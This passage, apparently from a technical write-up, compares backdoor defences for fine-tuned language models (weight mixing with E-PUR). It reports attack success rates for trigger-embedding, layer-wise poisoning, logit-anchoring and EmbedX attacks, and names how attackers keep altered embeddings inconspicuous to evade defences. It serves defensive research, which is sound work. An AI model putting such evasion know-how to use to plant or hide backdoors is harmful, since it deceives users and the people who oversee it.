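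The weight-level half of the defence matters most when an attacker keeps the embedding table inconspicuous. When Zhang and colleagues kept the trigger's embedding row fixed, selective mixing with E-PUR left attack success rates of 59.46% on SST-2 and 60.23% on QNLI, about 38 and 28 points higher than random mixing did. They also tested layer-wise poisoning, which trains the backdoor into individual layers, and logit anchoring, which keeps the model's outputs on clean texts close to those of a clean model. With E-PUR, random mixing lowered the success rates of both attacks on SST-2 to about 16%, while selective mixing left them at 42.79% and 28.38%, so adding E-PUR did not make up for a poor choice of weights to keep.

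EmbedX is another reason to combine the two approaches. If a reset missed one of the altered rows, a successful repair of the deeper weights could still disable that row. This follows from the attack's design but has not been tested.

Using both approaches when one would be enough lowers accuracy. Mixing with E-PUR reduced the clean accuracy of the classifier with a single poisoned row from 92.55% to 89.56%, whereas restoring only that row would have left accuracy unchanged. But a defender who has only the official base model for comparison cannot tell from the differences alone whether the other weights are safe to keep.
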